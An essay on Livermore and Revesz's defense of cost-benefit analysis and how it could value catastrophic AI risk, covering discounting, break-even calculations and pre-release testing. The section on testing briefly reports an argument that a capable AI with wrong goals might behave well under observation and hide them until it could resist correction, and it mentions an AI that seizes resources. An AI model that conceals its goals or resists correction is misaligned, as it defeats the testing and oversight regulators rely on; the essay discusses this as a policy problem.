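# Michael Livermore on cost-benefit analysis and the regulation of AI

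## What is regulatory cost-benefit analysis, and why do Livermore and Revesz defend it?

Cost-benefit analysis means estimating a policy's good and bad effects, in money where possible, to see whether the benefits justify the costs. US presidents have required federal agencies to do it for major regulations since 1981. For most of that time, industry groups favored the requirement and environmental groups opposed it. Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has spent much of his career arguing that this opposition was a mistake.

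Livermore was the founding executive director of the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University's law school from 2008 to 2013, and then moved to Virginia. He and Richard Revesz wrote two books on cost-benefit analysis, which deal mostly with pollution and health. Revesz was dean at NYU when they began and later ran the White House office that reviews regulations. In a 2022 essay, "Catastrophic Risk Review", Livermore extended the argument to dangers that threaten civilization, including AI.

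### How an agency analyzes a rule

Congress usually writes a statute in broad terms and leaves an agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), to fill in the details by issuing rules. For a major rule, the agency estimates costs and benefits against a baseline, meaning the world as it would be without the rule. It sends the draft and the analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In a step called regulatory review, OIRA's staff examine both and can press for changes or return the rule to the agency. The agency then publishes the proposal, takes public comments and answers the significant ones, a procedure called notice and comment. OIRA reviews the final version again before the agency issues it, and opponents can still challenge it in court.

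President Reagan set up the system shortly after taking office. His Executive Order 12291 barred agencies from issuing a major rule unless its potential benefits to society outweighed its potential costs, and required them to maximize the net benefit, as Farber explains in *Rethinking the Role of Cost-benefit Analysis* (2009). A rule was major if its economic effect exceeded $100 million, according to Hsu's *Whither Rationality?* (2022). President Clinton replaced the order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which kept OIRA's review but applied it to fewer rules, opened more of the process to the public, and required agencies to discuss who gains and who loses. It also softened the test by requiring that benefits justify the costs rather than outweigh them. The practical instructions are in Circular A-4, which OMB issued in 2003 and rewrote in 2023.

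The arithmetic is simple once the estimates exist. Suppose a rule on some air pollutant would lower the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 10 million people, preventing 100 deaths a year on average. If each person would pay $60 for that reduction in risk, then 100,000 people would together pay $6 million to prevent one expected death. That $6 million is the value of a statistical life. It is a price for small risks spread over many people, not the price of a particular person's life. The rule's benefits come to $600 million a year, so if compliance costs $400 million, the net benefit is $200 million. The benefits of a stricter version that prevents 120 deaths for $600 million also exceed its costs, but its net benefit is only $120 million, so an agency that wants the largest net benefit will choose the milder version.

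The result can reverse when the benefits come years later. Suppose the pollutant causes a cancer that kills people 20 years after exposure. Analysts then apply a discount rate, the percentage by which they reduce future costs and benefits for each year of delay to express them in today's terms. At 3 percent a year, $600 million in 20 years is worth about $332 million now, so the milder rule fails the cost-benefit test.

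### The argument of *Retaking Rationality*

The arithmetic of cost-benefit analysis does not itself favor polluters, but officials whose rules OIRA reviewed thought the reviews tended to weaken protections. Farber cites a survey of EPA political appointees, some from Republican administrations, in which 89 percent said OIRA rarely or never sought changes that would protect health and the environment more, and 75 percent said it often or always sought changes that would protect them less. Some complaints are to be expected from people whose work OIRA reviewed, but the figures are lopsided.

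In *Retaking Rationality* (2008), Revesz and Livermore accepted the complaint but held the critics partly responsible. Cost-benefit analysis requires decisions about which effects to count, what value to place on a life and how to treat the future. Trade associations and antiregulatory scholars took part in the debates over those decisions. Environmental groups, labor unions and other progressive organizations mostly did not, partly because they objected to the method altogether and partly because they had few economists. As a result, the decisions went against them, and OIRA and the courts used the resulting method to judge the rules these groups wanted. Since no president seemed likely to abandon cost-benefit analysis, Revesz and Livermore urged the groups to "mend, not end" it.

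In *Failing the cost-benefit test*, a Grist essay he wrote as the book came out, Revesz recalled serving on a committee that advised the EPA on cost-benefit methods during the Clinton years. Industry groups attended every meeting, but environmentalists never came. To show what they were passing up, he gave the example of an Indiana coal plant that emitted a little over 50,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year. OMB, which environmentalists regarded as their enemy, estimated the harm at $7,300 a ton, or more than $370 million a year for that plant.

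Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor and one of the method's best-known critics, thought the story of the empty chair was false. In Grist's *The efficient wasteland*, she pointed to more than a decade of books, articles and official comments, including her own, on how to make the analysis less biased. She thought OMB had ignored them because the bias was there from the start and served a purpose. In *A tool in the toolbox*, Revesz replied with a case where turning up had worked. When the Bush administration tried to give less weight to older people's deaths, environmentalists and AARP, the lobby for older Americans, fought the "senior death discount" and won.

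That was an easy case, since few politicians want to tell pensioners that their lives are worth less. Revesz and Livermore themselves report a harder case that suggests the opposite. Under Clinton, OIRA officials resisted the EPA when it wanted to use the latest economic research on the value of a statistical life. Good economics was available, but it did not settle the matter. The absence of environmental groups probably explains some of the bias, but it is hard to believe it explains all of it.

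The core of the book is a list of eight mistaken assumptions that Revesz and Livermore found in the practice of the time:

- *All unintended consequences are bad.* Analysts count the harm a rule does by accident and leave out the good it does by accident.
- *Wealth equals health.* Rules make people poorer and poorer people die sooner, so expensive rules must kill.
- *Older people are less valuable.* Preventing a death at 75 counts for less than preventing one at 35, because fewer years remain.
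- *People cannot adapt.* Analysts mark down years of life with an illness or disability, as though nobody ever adjusted to one.
- *People always want to put off bad things.* Analysts discount a cancer that appears decades after exposure and add nothing back for dread, for suffering, or for the fact that the victim never chose the risk.
- *We are worth more than our children.* Analysts discount benefits to future generations as if they were one person's delayed benefits.
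- *People value only what they use.* A wilderness is worth something to its visitors and nothing to people who are merely glad it exists.
- *Industry cannot adapt.* Cost forecasts assume that firms will go on using today's technology.

John Graham, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, had popularized the sensible idea of countervailing risks, which is that a rule that removes one danger can create another as a side effect. According to OUPblog, the blog of the book's publisher, a federal court used this logic in 1992 to make an agency consider whether stricter fuel-economy standards would make cars less safe. Those standards also reduce greenhouse gas emissions, and Revesz complained that the agency counted the extra crashes but ignored the reduction in emissions.

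Farber takes a more dramatic example from the book. Catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust, also remove carbon monoxide and so prevent accidental poisonings and suicides. He puts the saving at 25,000 lives a year. At $6 million each, that is $150 billion, more than seven times the combined yearly cost of all environmental rules from the preceding decade. The death count looks far too high, since suicides by all methods in the United States were about 30,000 a year. But even a tenth of the benefit would be worth $15 billion a year, and it is bad analysis to leave out that much because nobody intended it. By the time Farber wrote, OMB had already conceded the principle on paper and was advising agencies to count both good and bad side effects.

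"Wealth equals health" is the most inflammatory item on the list. Richer people live longer, and some advocates of cost-benefit analysis inferred that when a rule costs the public enough money, the lost income itself causes deaths. They estimated that a safety rule costing more than about $15 million for each life saved would kill more people than it protected. Graham called this "statistical murder". Revesz and Livermore's chapter *Fallacy 2* objects that correlation is not causation. Sick people earn less, so some of the link runs from health to wealth, and education raises both. If money does buy health, it seems to do so mainly for the poor, and nobody knew how much of the cost of compliance fell on them. Farber tests the estimate against 2008, when American households lost $10 trillion. At $15 million a death, that loss should have produced about 670,000 extra deaths.

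As for the assumption that industry cannot adapt, cost forecasts tend to be based on existing equipment, when a firm might redesign its process or invent something cheaper. Agencies also get many of their cost figures from the firms they are about to regulate, which have every reason to overestimate. Hsu gives the example of the federal acid rain rules, which the power companies' trade association predicted would cost its members $7.4 billion a year. The widely accepted figure for the actual cost is $726 million. A tenfold error is not typical, because this forecast came from a lobby and the program made adapting unusually easy by letting plants trade pollution allowances.

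The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a review of the second book that gives a better reason for caution. It cites an OMB report that compared agencies' forecasts with actual results. Agencies overestimated costs more often than they underestimated them, but they also tended to overestimate benefits, and overall they overstated the ratio of benefits to costs more often than they understated it. If that is right, correcting the eighth fallacy alone would make the analyses less accurate, and Revesz and Livermore need the other seven to show a net bias against regulation.

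Congress also received one-sided analyses. In *Putting The "benefit" Back In Cost-benefit Analysis* (2009), Livermore examined the EPA's study of a climate bill then before the Senate. The agency estimated that the bill would cost each household $80 to $111 a year, but left out the main benefits of slowing climate change. Livermore wanted the EPA to estimate the cost of doing nothing, including the "fat tail", the small chance of catastrophic outcomes.

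### What changed by *Reviving Rationality*

In *Retaking Rationality Two Years Later* (2011), Livermore and Revesz reported that the Obama administration had embraced cost-benefit analysis. The administration went on to issue strict rules on mercury, soot and vehicle fuel economy, supported by detailed analyses. Environmental groups grew more supportive of the method because it was now producing results they liked, and many Republicans grew less supportive for the same reason. When Livermore and Revesz published *Reviving Rationality* in 2020, they were defending cost-benefit analysis against the Republican Party, which had introduced it.

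Livermore and Revesz argue that the first Trump administration kept cost-benefit analysis in name but dropped its substance. It told agencies to repeal two rules for each new one and capped the total cost of new rules, without considering the benefits that would be lost with the repealed rules. Livermore and Revesz compare this to resolving to save $50 whatever happens, which may be wise if the $50 would only prevent a stubbed toe but is foolish if it would save a limb. The Cato review responds that families and firms do live within budgets, and often turn down worthwhile purchases because the money has run out. This is a fair defense of having some limit on regulatory costs, but it doesn't justify ignoring benefits when choosing what to cut.

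The carbon rules for power plants show how an administration can change the method. Obama's Clean Power Plan of 2015 aimed to cut the sector's greenhouse gas emissions to 32 percent below their 2005 level by 2030, at an initial cost of $1 billion to $2 billion a year. The estimate of its climate benefits depended on the social cost of carbon, which is the estimated harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide. Timothy Brennan's *Reviving Rationality: Three Cheers, Four Caveats* puts that figure at $43 a ton in Obama's power-plant rules and $1 in Trump's. The climate science on the record was the same, but the Trump administration had stopped counting harm to people outside the United States and gave much less weight to future harm. For example, a measure that costs $1 billion a year and avoids 100 million tons a year (round numbers, not the plan's own) would have annual climate benefits of $4.3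 billion at $43 a ton, more than four times its cost, but only $100 million at $1 a ton, a tenth of its cost.

Brennan, an economist who admires the book, does not think this was simply bad economics, because whose gains and losses should count is a question of standing that one has to answer before the analysis starts. If a policy costs Americans $5 and brings foreigners $10, there may be excellent moral reasons to adopt it, but in his view cost-benefit analysis cannot supply them. He thinks Livermore and Revesz present an ethical choice as part of the science, which makes people with other values look like science deniers. He seems right that the choice is ethical. Livermore and Revesz's criticism is stronger where the Trump administration contradicted itself. For example, it repeated the first fallacy twelve years later by counting the side effects of fuel-economy rules on road safety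 but not the fall in other pollutants that came with controls on mercury.

The Supreme Court blocked the Clean Power Plan in 2016, and it never took effect. By 2019, the power sector's emissions had still fallen to 33 percent below their 2005 level. The Cato review treats this as evidence that agencies forecast badly, since the country got the benefits the EPA had promised without paying for the rule. But industry also adapted faster than expected. A rule that required only what power companies were about to do anyway would have brought few benefits, but it would also have cost very little.

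Revesz's main evidence that the abuse failed is the Trump administration's record in court. In NYU Law's *Rationality, the sequel* (2021), he put its success rate in defending its rules at about 20 percent, compared with a historical norm of about 70 percent. Obama's agencies had left detailed analyses, and judges wanted equally serious reasons for undoing the rules. It is unclear from these figures how many of the losses were about economics, since the administration also skipped procedural steps and misread statutes.

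*Reviving Rationality* calls for more and better analysis. It recommends that agencies compare the forecasts made for old rules with what happened, so that later forecasts improve, and that they put real effort into measuring how a rule's costs and benefits fall on different groups. Livermore and Revesz also want Democrats to present themselves as the party that takes evidence seriously, because they think well-supported rules survive a change of president. Hsu adds that every time a court accepts a more rigorous analysis, it becomes harder for the next agency to get away with a worse one.

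### Objections to the method

Heinzerling's deepest objection, that turning effects into dollars destroys information, would remain even after all eight corrections. Her example is a clean air rule that the EPA found would save over 13,000 lives in 2010 and prevent the loss of 180,000 school days to asthma. The cost-benefit tables listed these effects as almost $57 billion in life-saving benefits and almost $8 million in educational ones. That implies about $4.4 million a life and $44 a school day. The school-day figure is so low because most of the lost days were valued at zero, on the grounds that nobody lost wages if a child's mother did not work outside the home. Effects that analysts cannot price may be left out altogether. Farber mentions a rule protecting sixty million acres of roadless national forest, to which OMB assigned a benefit of $219,000.

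Revesz replies that regulators cannot avoid the comparison. Many pollutants, including, he says, all carcinogens, do some harm at any concentration, so there is no safe level at which to set the limit. Regulators have to decide how much risk to accept, and it is hard to see how they could do that without considering the cost of a stricter limit. This is a strong argument for weighing costs against benefits, but a weaker one for weighing them entirely in dollars, because an agency could print Heinzerling's two lists side by side. Hsu gives the economists' usual response, that a rough price for clean air is better than an implicit price of zero, but he finds no general answer to how rough a price can be before it stops being useful. He defends the method on the pragmatic ground that no other approach puts the pros and cons on one scale.

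Worry about false precision comes mainly from the other political side. When Revesz's essay appeared in 2008, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Revesz on Rehabilitating Cost-Benefit Analysis* agreed that the method was not inherently antiregulatory, but warned against exact-looking totals that hide how uncertain the inputs are. It added that a positive net benefit does not by itself make a policy good. Comparing old forecasts with results would help with rules that resemble earlier ones, but much less with problems that have no track record.

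Livermore and Revesz concede more to the objection about distribution than to any other. The method measures benefits by what people would pay, and rich people can pay more. A rule can also pass a cost-benefit test even if it causes one town to lose its main employer. Clinton and Obama both told agencies to look at such effects, and Revesz admits that the results fell short. He wants standard measures but says scholars have not agreed on any. Brennan's modest suggestion is that every analysis include ideas for how Congress might compensate the losers, since agencies have no power to do so themselves.

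Farber finds Livermore and Revesz persuasive about the bias but doubts that fixing it would change much. Many environmental statutes tell the EPA to use some other standard, and in those cases a cost-benefit analysis can only inform the agency's decision. He also thinks the uncertainty about climate change is too great for the method to give much guidance, and he would rather have policies that guard against the worst outcomes.

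It is uncertain whether both parties will ever accept cost-benefit analysis again. Livermore and Revesz's first book was not very conciliatory. DeMuth and Ginsburg, who had both run OIRA under Reagan, wrote in *Rationalism in Regulation* (2010) that it was a "jarring combination" of political polemic and careful argument and succeeded as neither. Livermore and Revesz wrote in *The Future of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, their closing reply to a symposium on their second book, that a stable consensus might return or that Trump might have started a "death spiral" for the method. They were encouraged by President Biden's early commitment to it and hoped that later presidents would take Trump's losses in court as a warning.

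According to the Paris IAS's summary of a talk on the method's political economy, by 2024 Livermore was describing it as ironic that Democrats now used what had looked like a Republican imposition as a tool for the ecological transition. This vindicates the first book but creates a problem for the second, because a party can easily discard a method it associates with the other party's agenda. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and that month ordered agencies to find ten rules to repeal for every new one.

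## Can cost-benefit analysis put a value on catastrophic risk from AI?

Most of the rules in the two books concern pollutants that have already harmed people, so analysts have past cases to count. They have no such record for an AI catastrophe, which could kill far more people than any pollutant. In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, Livermore (2022) named three weaknesses that lead analysts to undervalue preventing catastrophes. He still thought that some steps the US could already take on advanced AI would pass a cost-benefit test with existing methods, and that institutions were a bigger obstacle than method. He gave no calculation for AI.

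### Distant harm, future people and effects without a price

One weakness is discounting. If a harm H will occur t years from now and the yearly discount rate is r, its value today is

H / (1 + r)^t

Livermore's example is a trillion-dollar harm 500 years away. Discounting at 5 percent a year divides the harm by about 39 billion, making it worth a little over $25 today, so spending $30 to prevent it would fail a cost-benefit test.

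In their first book, Revesz and Livermore had objected to discounting benefits to future generations as if they were one person's delayed benefits. Someone who prefers $100 now to $100 in ten years is choosing for themselves, but people born in 2500 have made no such choice. Economists also discount because money can earn a return. If $25 really grew at 5 percent for 500 years, it would yield a trillion dollars to compensate the victims of a future harm. That argument is reasonable for a damaged coastline, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

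One reason to discount, that the future may never arrive, does apply to extinction. But *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the usual discount rates are far higher than the yearly probability of a global catastrophe. Its baseline calculation therefore uses a rate of zero.

The second weakness Livermore identifies is in how analysts add up lives. The obvious way to price everyone's death is to multiply the value of a statistical life by the population. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about particle accelerators that some people feared could destroy the Earth, does this with $5 million a life and the roughly 6.8 billion people then alive, and gets $34 quadrillion. The judge Richard Posner had estimated that extinction would cost at least $600 trillion, and had assigned a lower value to a life when the chance of losing it was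 tiny. *The Black Hole Case* rightly objects that a life is not worth less because the threat to it is unlikely.

Multiplying in this way leaves out everyone who would have been born later. *The Black Hole Case* suggests including them by valuing each year of life at $129,000. At that value, one more century with 8 billion people alive would add about $100 quadrillion before discounting, and ten centuries would add ten times as much. The total then depends mainly on how long the analyst thinks humanity would otherwise have lasted, which nobody knows.

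The third weakness is that some effects have no accepted price. Livermore describes a superintelligent AI that is indifferent to human well-being and takes resources for its own aims while humanity stagnates. Many people might survive this scenario, so the value of a statistical life would leave out most of the loss.

### The discount rate in Circular A-4

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 told agencies to use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. The White House released a draft revision in April 2023 and replaced the circular that November, while Revesz was running OIRA. The new version dropped the 7 percent rate and set a default of 2 percent, falling in stages to 1.1 percent for effects in the distant future. Livermore co-signed a letter on the subject in *Science* that year. Cordes (2026), one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, recalls in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect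 the Advances in Scholarship* having supported a revision, with caveats.

In a footnote on catastrophic risk, the draft also encouraged analysts to consider whether a rule might impose costs on future generations. LawAI, the institute that had published Livermore's essay, welcomed the footnote but wanted a minimum time frame for the analysis and an explicit mention of existential threats.

President Trump's order to repeal ten rules for each new one also revoked the 2023 Circular and brought back the 2003 text. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB rescinded the 2023 version in February 2025. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that the EPA then changed the discount rate it tells its staff to use and removed a link to the guidance that had specified 2 percent.

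### How much must a rule reduce the risk?

Break-even analysis allows an agency to proceed without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. It works out how large the benefit must be to cover the cost, and then asks whether the rule could plausibly achieve that much. The example here is an illustration, not any agency's estimate. US agencies valued a statistical life at roughly $12 million in 2021, so $13 million allows for some growth since then. For 340 million people, that prices the death of everyone in the United States at $4.42 quadrillion. A rule that costs $1 billion a year breaks even if it reduces the yearly chance of that outcome by

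$1 billion / ($13 million × 340 million) ≈ 1 in 4.4 million

The cost is about $3 a person per year.

Now suppose that $1 billion spent this year reduces the chance of a catastrophe 50 years from now. The reduction has to be larger to justify the cost, because discounting shrinks the benefit. The table shows how much larger at each official rate, along with the value today of Livermore's trillion-dollar harm.

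| Discount rate | Reduction in risk needed, 50 years ahead | Value today of $1 trillion in 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in 1.6 million | $50 million |
| 3% | 1 in 1 million | $380,000 |
| 7% | 1 in 150,000 | a fifth of a cent |

The choice of discount rate determines the result over 500 years. Over 50 years, raising the rate from 2 to 7 percent makes the required risk reduction about eleven times larger, but that reduction is still small compared with published estimates of the danger. In one survey, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. If the risk of everyone dying were that high, the $1 billion would have to remove only one part in 7,500 of it, even at 7 percent. Discounting is therefore a smaller problem for AI than Livermore's example suggests, as long as the danger falls within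 the next few decades.

It is less clear whether the value of a statistical life means anything at this scale. US agencies derive it mainly from the extra pay that workers accept for slightly riskier jobs, where the added risk is often around 1 in 10,000. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies it to a 1 percent risk of death. At $10 million a life, each person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid that risk, which is more than a year of US output per person, about $86,000 according to Stanford GSB (2026). The $4.42 quadrillion in the example is about 150 years of US output, so it cannot be what Americans would actually pay.

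In the break-even example each person pays only $3, so the limit on what people can afford doesn't matter. But the value of a statistical life is estimated from the wages of workers who accept a risk of dying while their families and everyone else live on. Those wages don't measure what the workers would pay to prevent the deaths of their children and everyone they know at the same moment. That amount is probably higher, but there is no market in which to observe it.

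Jones uses an economic model to account for the limit on what people can afford. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified, even when he gives no weight to future generations. For the United States that is about $290 billion a year. Using a different model, Growiec and Prettner find in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if that risk is as low as 1 percent.

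The break-even example also omits the benefits the public would lose if a rule delayed useful AI, which could be worth far more than the cost of compliance. Growiec and Prettner account for these benefits by assuming that transformative AI would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year. With a 3 percent discount rate, they still find that society should develop it only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent.

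### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think the existing estimates are good enough to act on. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that the next century carries a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 percent chance of one from engineered pandemics and a 5 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

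They then consider a package of measures, including vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since they define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people, the package would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, put all the benefits at the end of the decade and discount them at 7 percent. The benefits still come to $646 billion. With assumptions they consider more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million a life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

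The result depends on the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They also show that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves just by making another Covid less likely, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. The AI measures have no similar record to support them, but they are a small part of the package, at up to $10 billion. On the same cautious assumptions, that spending breaks even if it reduces the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. I find a reduction of that size easy to believe, but no data could confirm it.

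Shulman and Thornley count only American lives, and about 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. They don't want governments to treat the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad, because this would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject those sacrifices. If they are right, the second weakness Livermore identifies understates the benefits, but fully correcting it would make the method politically useless. Murphy (2023), reviewing Livermore's essay in *Armageddon, but with OIRA Instead of Bruce Willis*, also thought it plausible that the best measures would be so clearly beneficial that the problems of method would hardly matter.

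Other economists think putting numbers on such risks is a mistake. John Kay and Mervyn King, for example, hold that anyone who assigns probabilities to nuclear annihilation or "our subjection to robots" is misleading people. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a paper from the same LawAI series as Livermore's, replies that officials cannot avoid betting on the size of the risk, because doing nothing is also a choice and makes sense only if the risk is low enough. In the break-even example, an official can justify rejecting the $1 billion rule only by believing that it would reduce the yearly risk by less than 1 in 4.4 million, though the calculation doesn't show whether that belief is correct.

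Phillips-Robins also rejects the main alternative, the precautionary principle, under which regulators guard against extreme threats even when their probability is unknown. In its strict form, they choose the option with the least bad worst case. A regulator following it would have to refuse a heart drug that would save thousands of lives over a 0.001 percent chance that the trials had missed a serious danger. The principle could support either building AI or banning it, because AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity, so both choices have terrible worst cases.

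He doesn't trust the numbers completely either. Some risks have "fat tails", meaning that extreme outcomes are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under some standard assumptions, a fat enough tail makes the expected loss infinite, so society should spend nearly all its income on prevention. Analysts can avoid this by capping the loss at the value of human extinction, but then the answer depends heavily on where they put the cap. A tiny probability of an enormous harm can also outweigh a near-certain benefit, such as saving several thousand people from air pollution. Phillips-Robins thinks a claim that a policy will save billions should make officials suspicious. He wants agencies to start with a cost-benefit analysis but also to make a convincing case in words.

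Broughel, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, is more worried about this problem. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel warns of "Pascal's mugging", in which the remotest chance of human extinction seems to justify any cost. The break-even formula has this weakness, because it would approve a rule costing $1 trillion a year if the rule reduced the yearly risk by just 1 in 4,420. Broughel wants regulators to put less weight on the cost-benefit total in such cases, and to demand evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work.

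I think the demand for evidence that the solution works is the stronger of the two demands. A 5 or 10 percent risk is not remote, although Shulman and Thornley admit that machine learning researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in the wording. The tiny probability in the break-even example is the chance that a particular rule prevents the catastrophe. A useless rule would not reduce the risk, and a harmful one could increase it. Broughel gives the example of a pause that holds back careful developers while rogue states or terrorists catch up.

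Broughel goes further and argues that the default should be resilience, which means relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with whatever happens. In his table of eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence, resilience is clearly better in four and prevention in none. But this count is of little use without the probability of each scenario, and in one of the four, such AI is scientifically impossible. He does accept strict oversight when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. He would restrict access to AI software likely to give people easy ways to make dangerous pathogens.

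### Testing before release

A regulator who doesn't know how dangerous a system is could also try to find out before deciding. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model this choice over two periods. Each user gains u from an AI system but suffers an expected harm i, and each additional user also causes an expected harm e to every household. If there are N households and one developer, releasing the system benefits society only if

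u − i ≥ (N + 1)e

The developer bears only its own share of the harm to others, so it will release the system whenever u − i ≥ e. It will therefore find many releases worthwhile even though they are bad for society.

The usual economic remedy is to tax the developer for the damage. This works in the model if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks. If the developer is more optimistic than the regulator, it expects a small tax bill and releases the system anyway. The regulator could charge in advance instead, but the right tax depends on the developer's private beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

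Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage rule does better. When the expected harm is low, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it limits the system to a test group, then approves or withdraws it depending on the results. The best size for the group depends on how much the test is likely to reveal and how much harm it could do. Unlike a tax on damages, the rule still works when the developer could not pay for the harm. Financial regulators already use a version of this in "sandboxes", where firms try new products on limited groups of customers.

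Information can be worth waiting for, most of all when a decision is irreversible. Suppose an AI system has a 90 percent chance of bringing $10 billion in benefits and a 10 percent chance of doing $200 billion in damage. Releasing it now loses $11 billion on average, so without a test the best choice is to keep it off the market and gain nothing. A $1 billion test that shows whether the system is harmful raises the average gain to $8 billion. If the regulator could instead withdraw a harmful system after only $20 billion in damage, releasing it at once would gain $7 billion on average, and the test would add only $1 billion.

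In 2013, Livermore wrote about the value of waiting for information before drilling for offshore oil. The comparison with AI is only partly reassuring, because a government that delays drilling keeps the oil and still learns about prices and drilling technology. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator learns nothing unless some people use the system. The model also assumes that withdrawing the system in the second period ends the harm. That may be true of a biased lending program, but not of a model that anyone can download or one that has helped somebody release a pathogen.

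The model also assumes that tests are informative. Shulman and Thornley describe simulated organisms that behaved differently under observation to avoid a penalty for reproducing. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals would have reason to perform well in training and hide those goals until it could resist correction. A regulator could then approve the system because it tested well and have no way to withdraw it later.

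## Why would agencies neglect AI risk, and what does Livermore propose?

OIRA's review begins when an agency submits a draft rule, so if no agency drafts one, nobody has to estimate the cost of doing nothing. Livermore thinks this gap matters more for catastrophic risks than any flaw in how analysts value them. He considers government far more likely to contribute to a catastrophe by failing to act than to cause one with a badly designed rule.

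Agencies choose what to work on with limited staff and money, under pressure from courts, Congress, the White House and lobbies. None of these formally asks which project would do the most good. Suppose an agency has time for only one of two rules, one with net benefits of $200 million and the other with $2 billion. If it picks the $200 million rule, OIRA will check the analysis and perhaps suggest minor changes, and a court may review it later. Neither will ask why the agency didn't work on the other rule.

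### Do agencies regulate too much?

Livermore thinks it is a caricature to say that agencies regulate at every opportunity. If they did, the gap would be harmless, because they would propose all the worthwhile rules along with some bad ones, and OIRA would only have to remove the bad ones.

In a well-known argument that agencies regulate too much, the economist William Niskanen claimed that agency heads seek bigger budgets and wider powers to raise their own pay and prestige. Livermore replies that a bigger budget does little for an agency head's salary and brings more controversy and hostile oversight. Some heads even want to shrink their agencies, as several of Trump's first-term appointees apparently did. Other economists point out that established firms lobby for rules that keep out competitors, but these firms also lobby against rules that would cost them money, and the public that bears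 the harm is less well organized.

A better argument is that people who believe in their agency's mission can pursue it too far. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, still cite this "tunnel vision" as a reason to value OIRA's broader view. Livermore accepts that this happens, but many officials took the job for the pay or out of a general wish to serve the public.

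The law also discourages agencies from acting. To issue a rule, an agency must gather data, answer comments and defend the result in court, where it can lose years of work. It faces almost none of this if it does nothing. A legal provision lets courts order an agency to stop delaying, but plaintiffs have to prove so much that Livermore calls it nearly a dead letter. Shapiro, in *Rulemaking Inaction and the Failure of Administrative Law*, criticizes the courts' "abject deference" and wants judges to demand better explanations from agencies that say they have higher priorities.

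This is a good case against assuming that agencies generally overregulate, but it doesn't show that they generally do too little. Livermore himself says that the balance varies by policy area.

Livermore and Revesz (2013), in *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction*, had already used the point to rethink OIRA's purpose. They thought OIRA was best justified as a defense against capture, in which an organized interest group gets an agency to serve it at the public's expense. A lobby that deals with one agency for years can cultivate it. OIRA is harder to cultivate because it handles every subject and consults other agencies, and because presidents have traditionally chosen OIRA heads with few ties to particular lobbies. But a captured agency may well do too little, and OIRA doesn't check for inaction.

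*The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review*, published in The Regulatory Review, proposed that OIRA examine petitions for new rules that agencies had denied or left unanswered. Revesz and Livermore (2009) had earlier described how this might work in a memo to OIRA, *New Executive Order Governing Regulatory Review*. Each agency would list the year's petitions before its annual planning meeting with OIRA, and petitioners could submit a cost-benefit case for the rule they wanted. The agency would still make the final decision.

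Industry might dominate the petitions too. Walters (2019) traced every petition submitted to three agencies from 2000 to 2016 and found little evidence of outright capture, although businesses may have petitioned more than public interest groups and individuals. The larger problem for AI is that a petition is useless unless some agency has the power to grant it.

### Why nobody was in charge of AI risk

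In 2022, Livermore could not identify even a default agency responsible for noticing the dangers of advanced AI. Other catastrophic risks had the opposite problem. During the Covid pandemic, so many federal, state and local bodies shared responsibility that they struggled to coordinate. On climate change, the EPA had taken the lead, but at least six other federal agencies worked on research or policy.

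He also blames electoral politics. Most of the people a global catastrophe would harm live in other countries or have not been born, so they can't vote in US elections. Even voters who would be affected have little reason to think about a danger that probably won't arrive in their lifetimes. His example is an asteroid strike with a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. The chance of at least one strike in 50,000 years is

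1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^50,000 ≈ 4.9%

Over a decade it is only about 1 in 100,000, so a politician who ignores asteroids will almost certainly get away with it.

This explanation fits AI less well. If the 5 percent risk in the survey of machine learning researchers were spread evenly over 50 years, it would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, a thousand times the asteroid risk. Many of today's voters would be exposed to it, so long time horizons can't be the main reason for neglecting AI.

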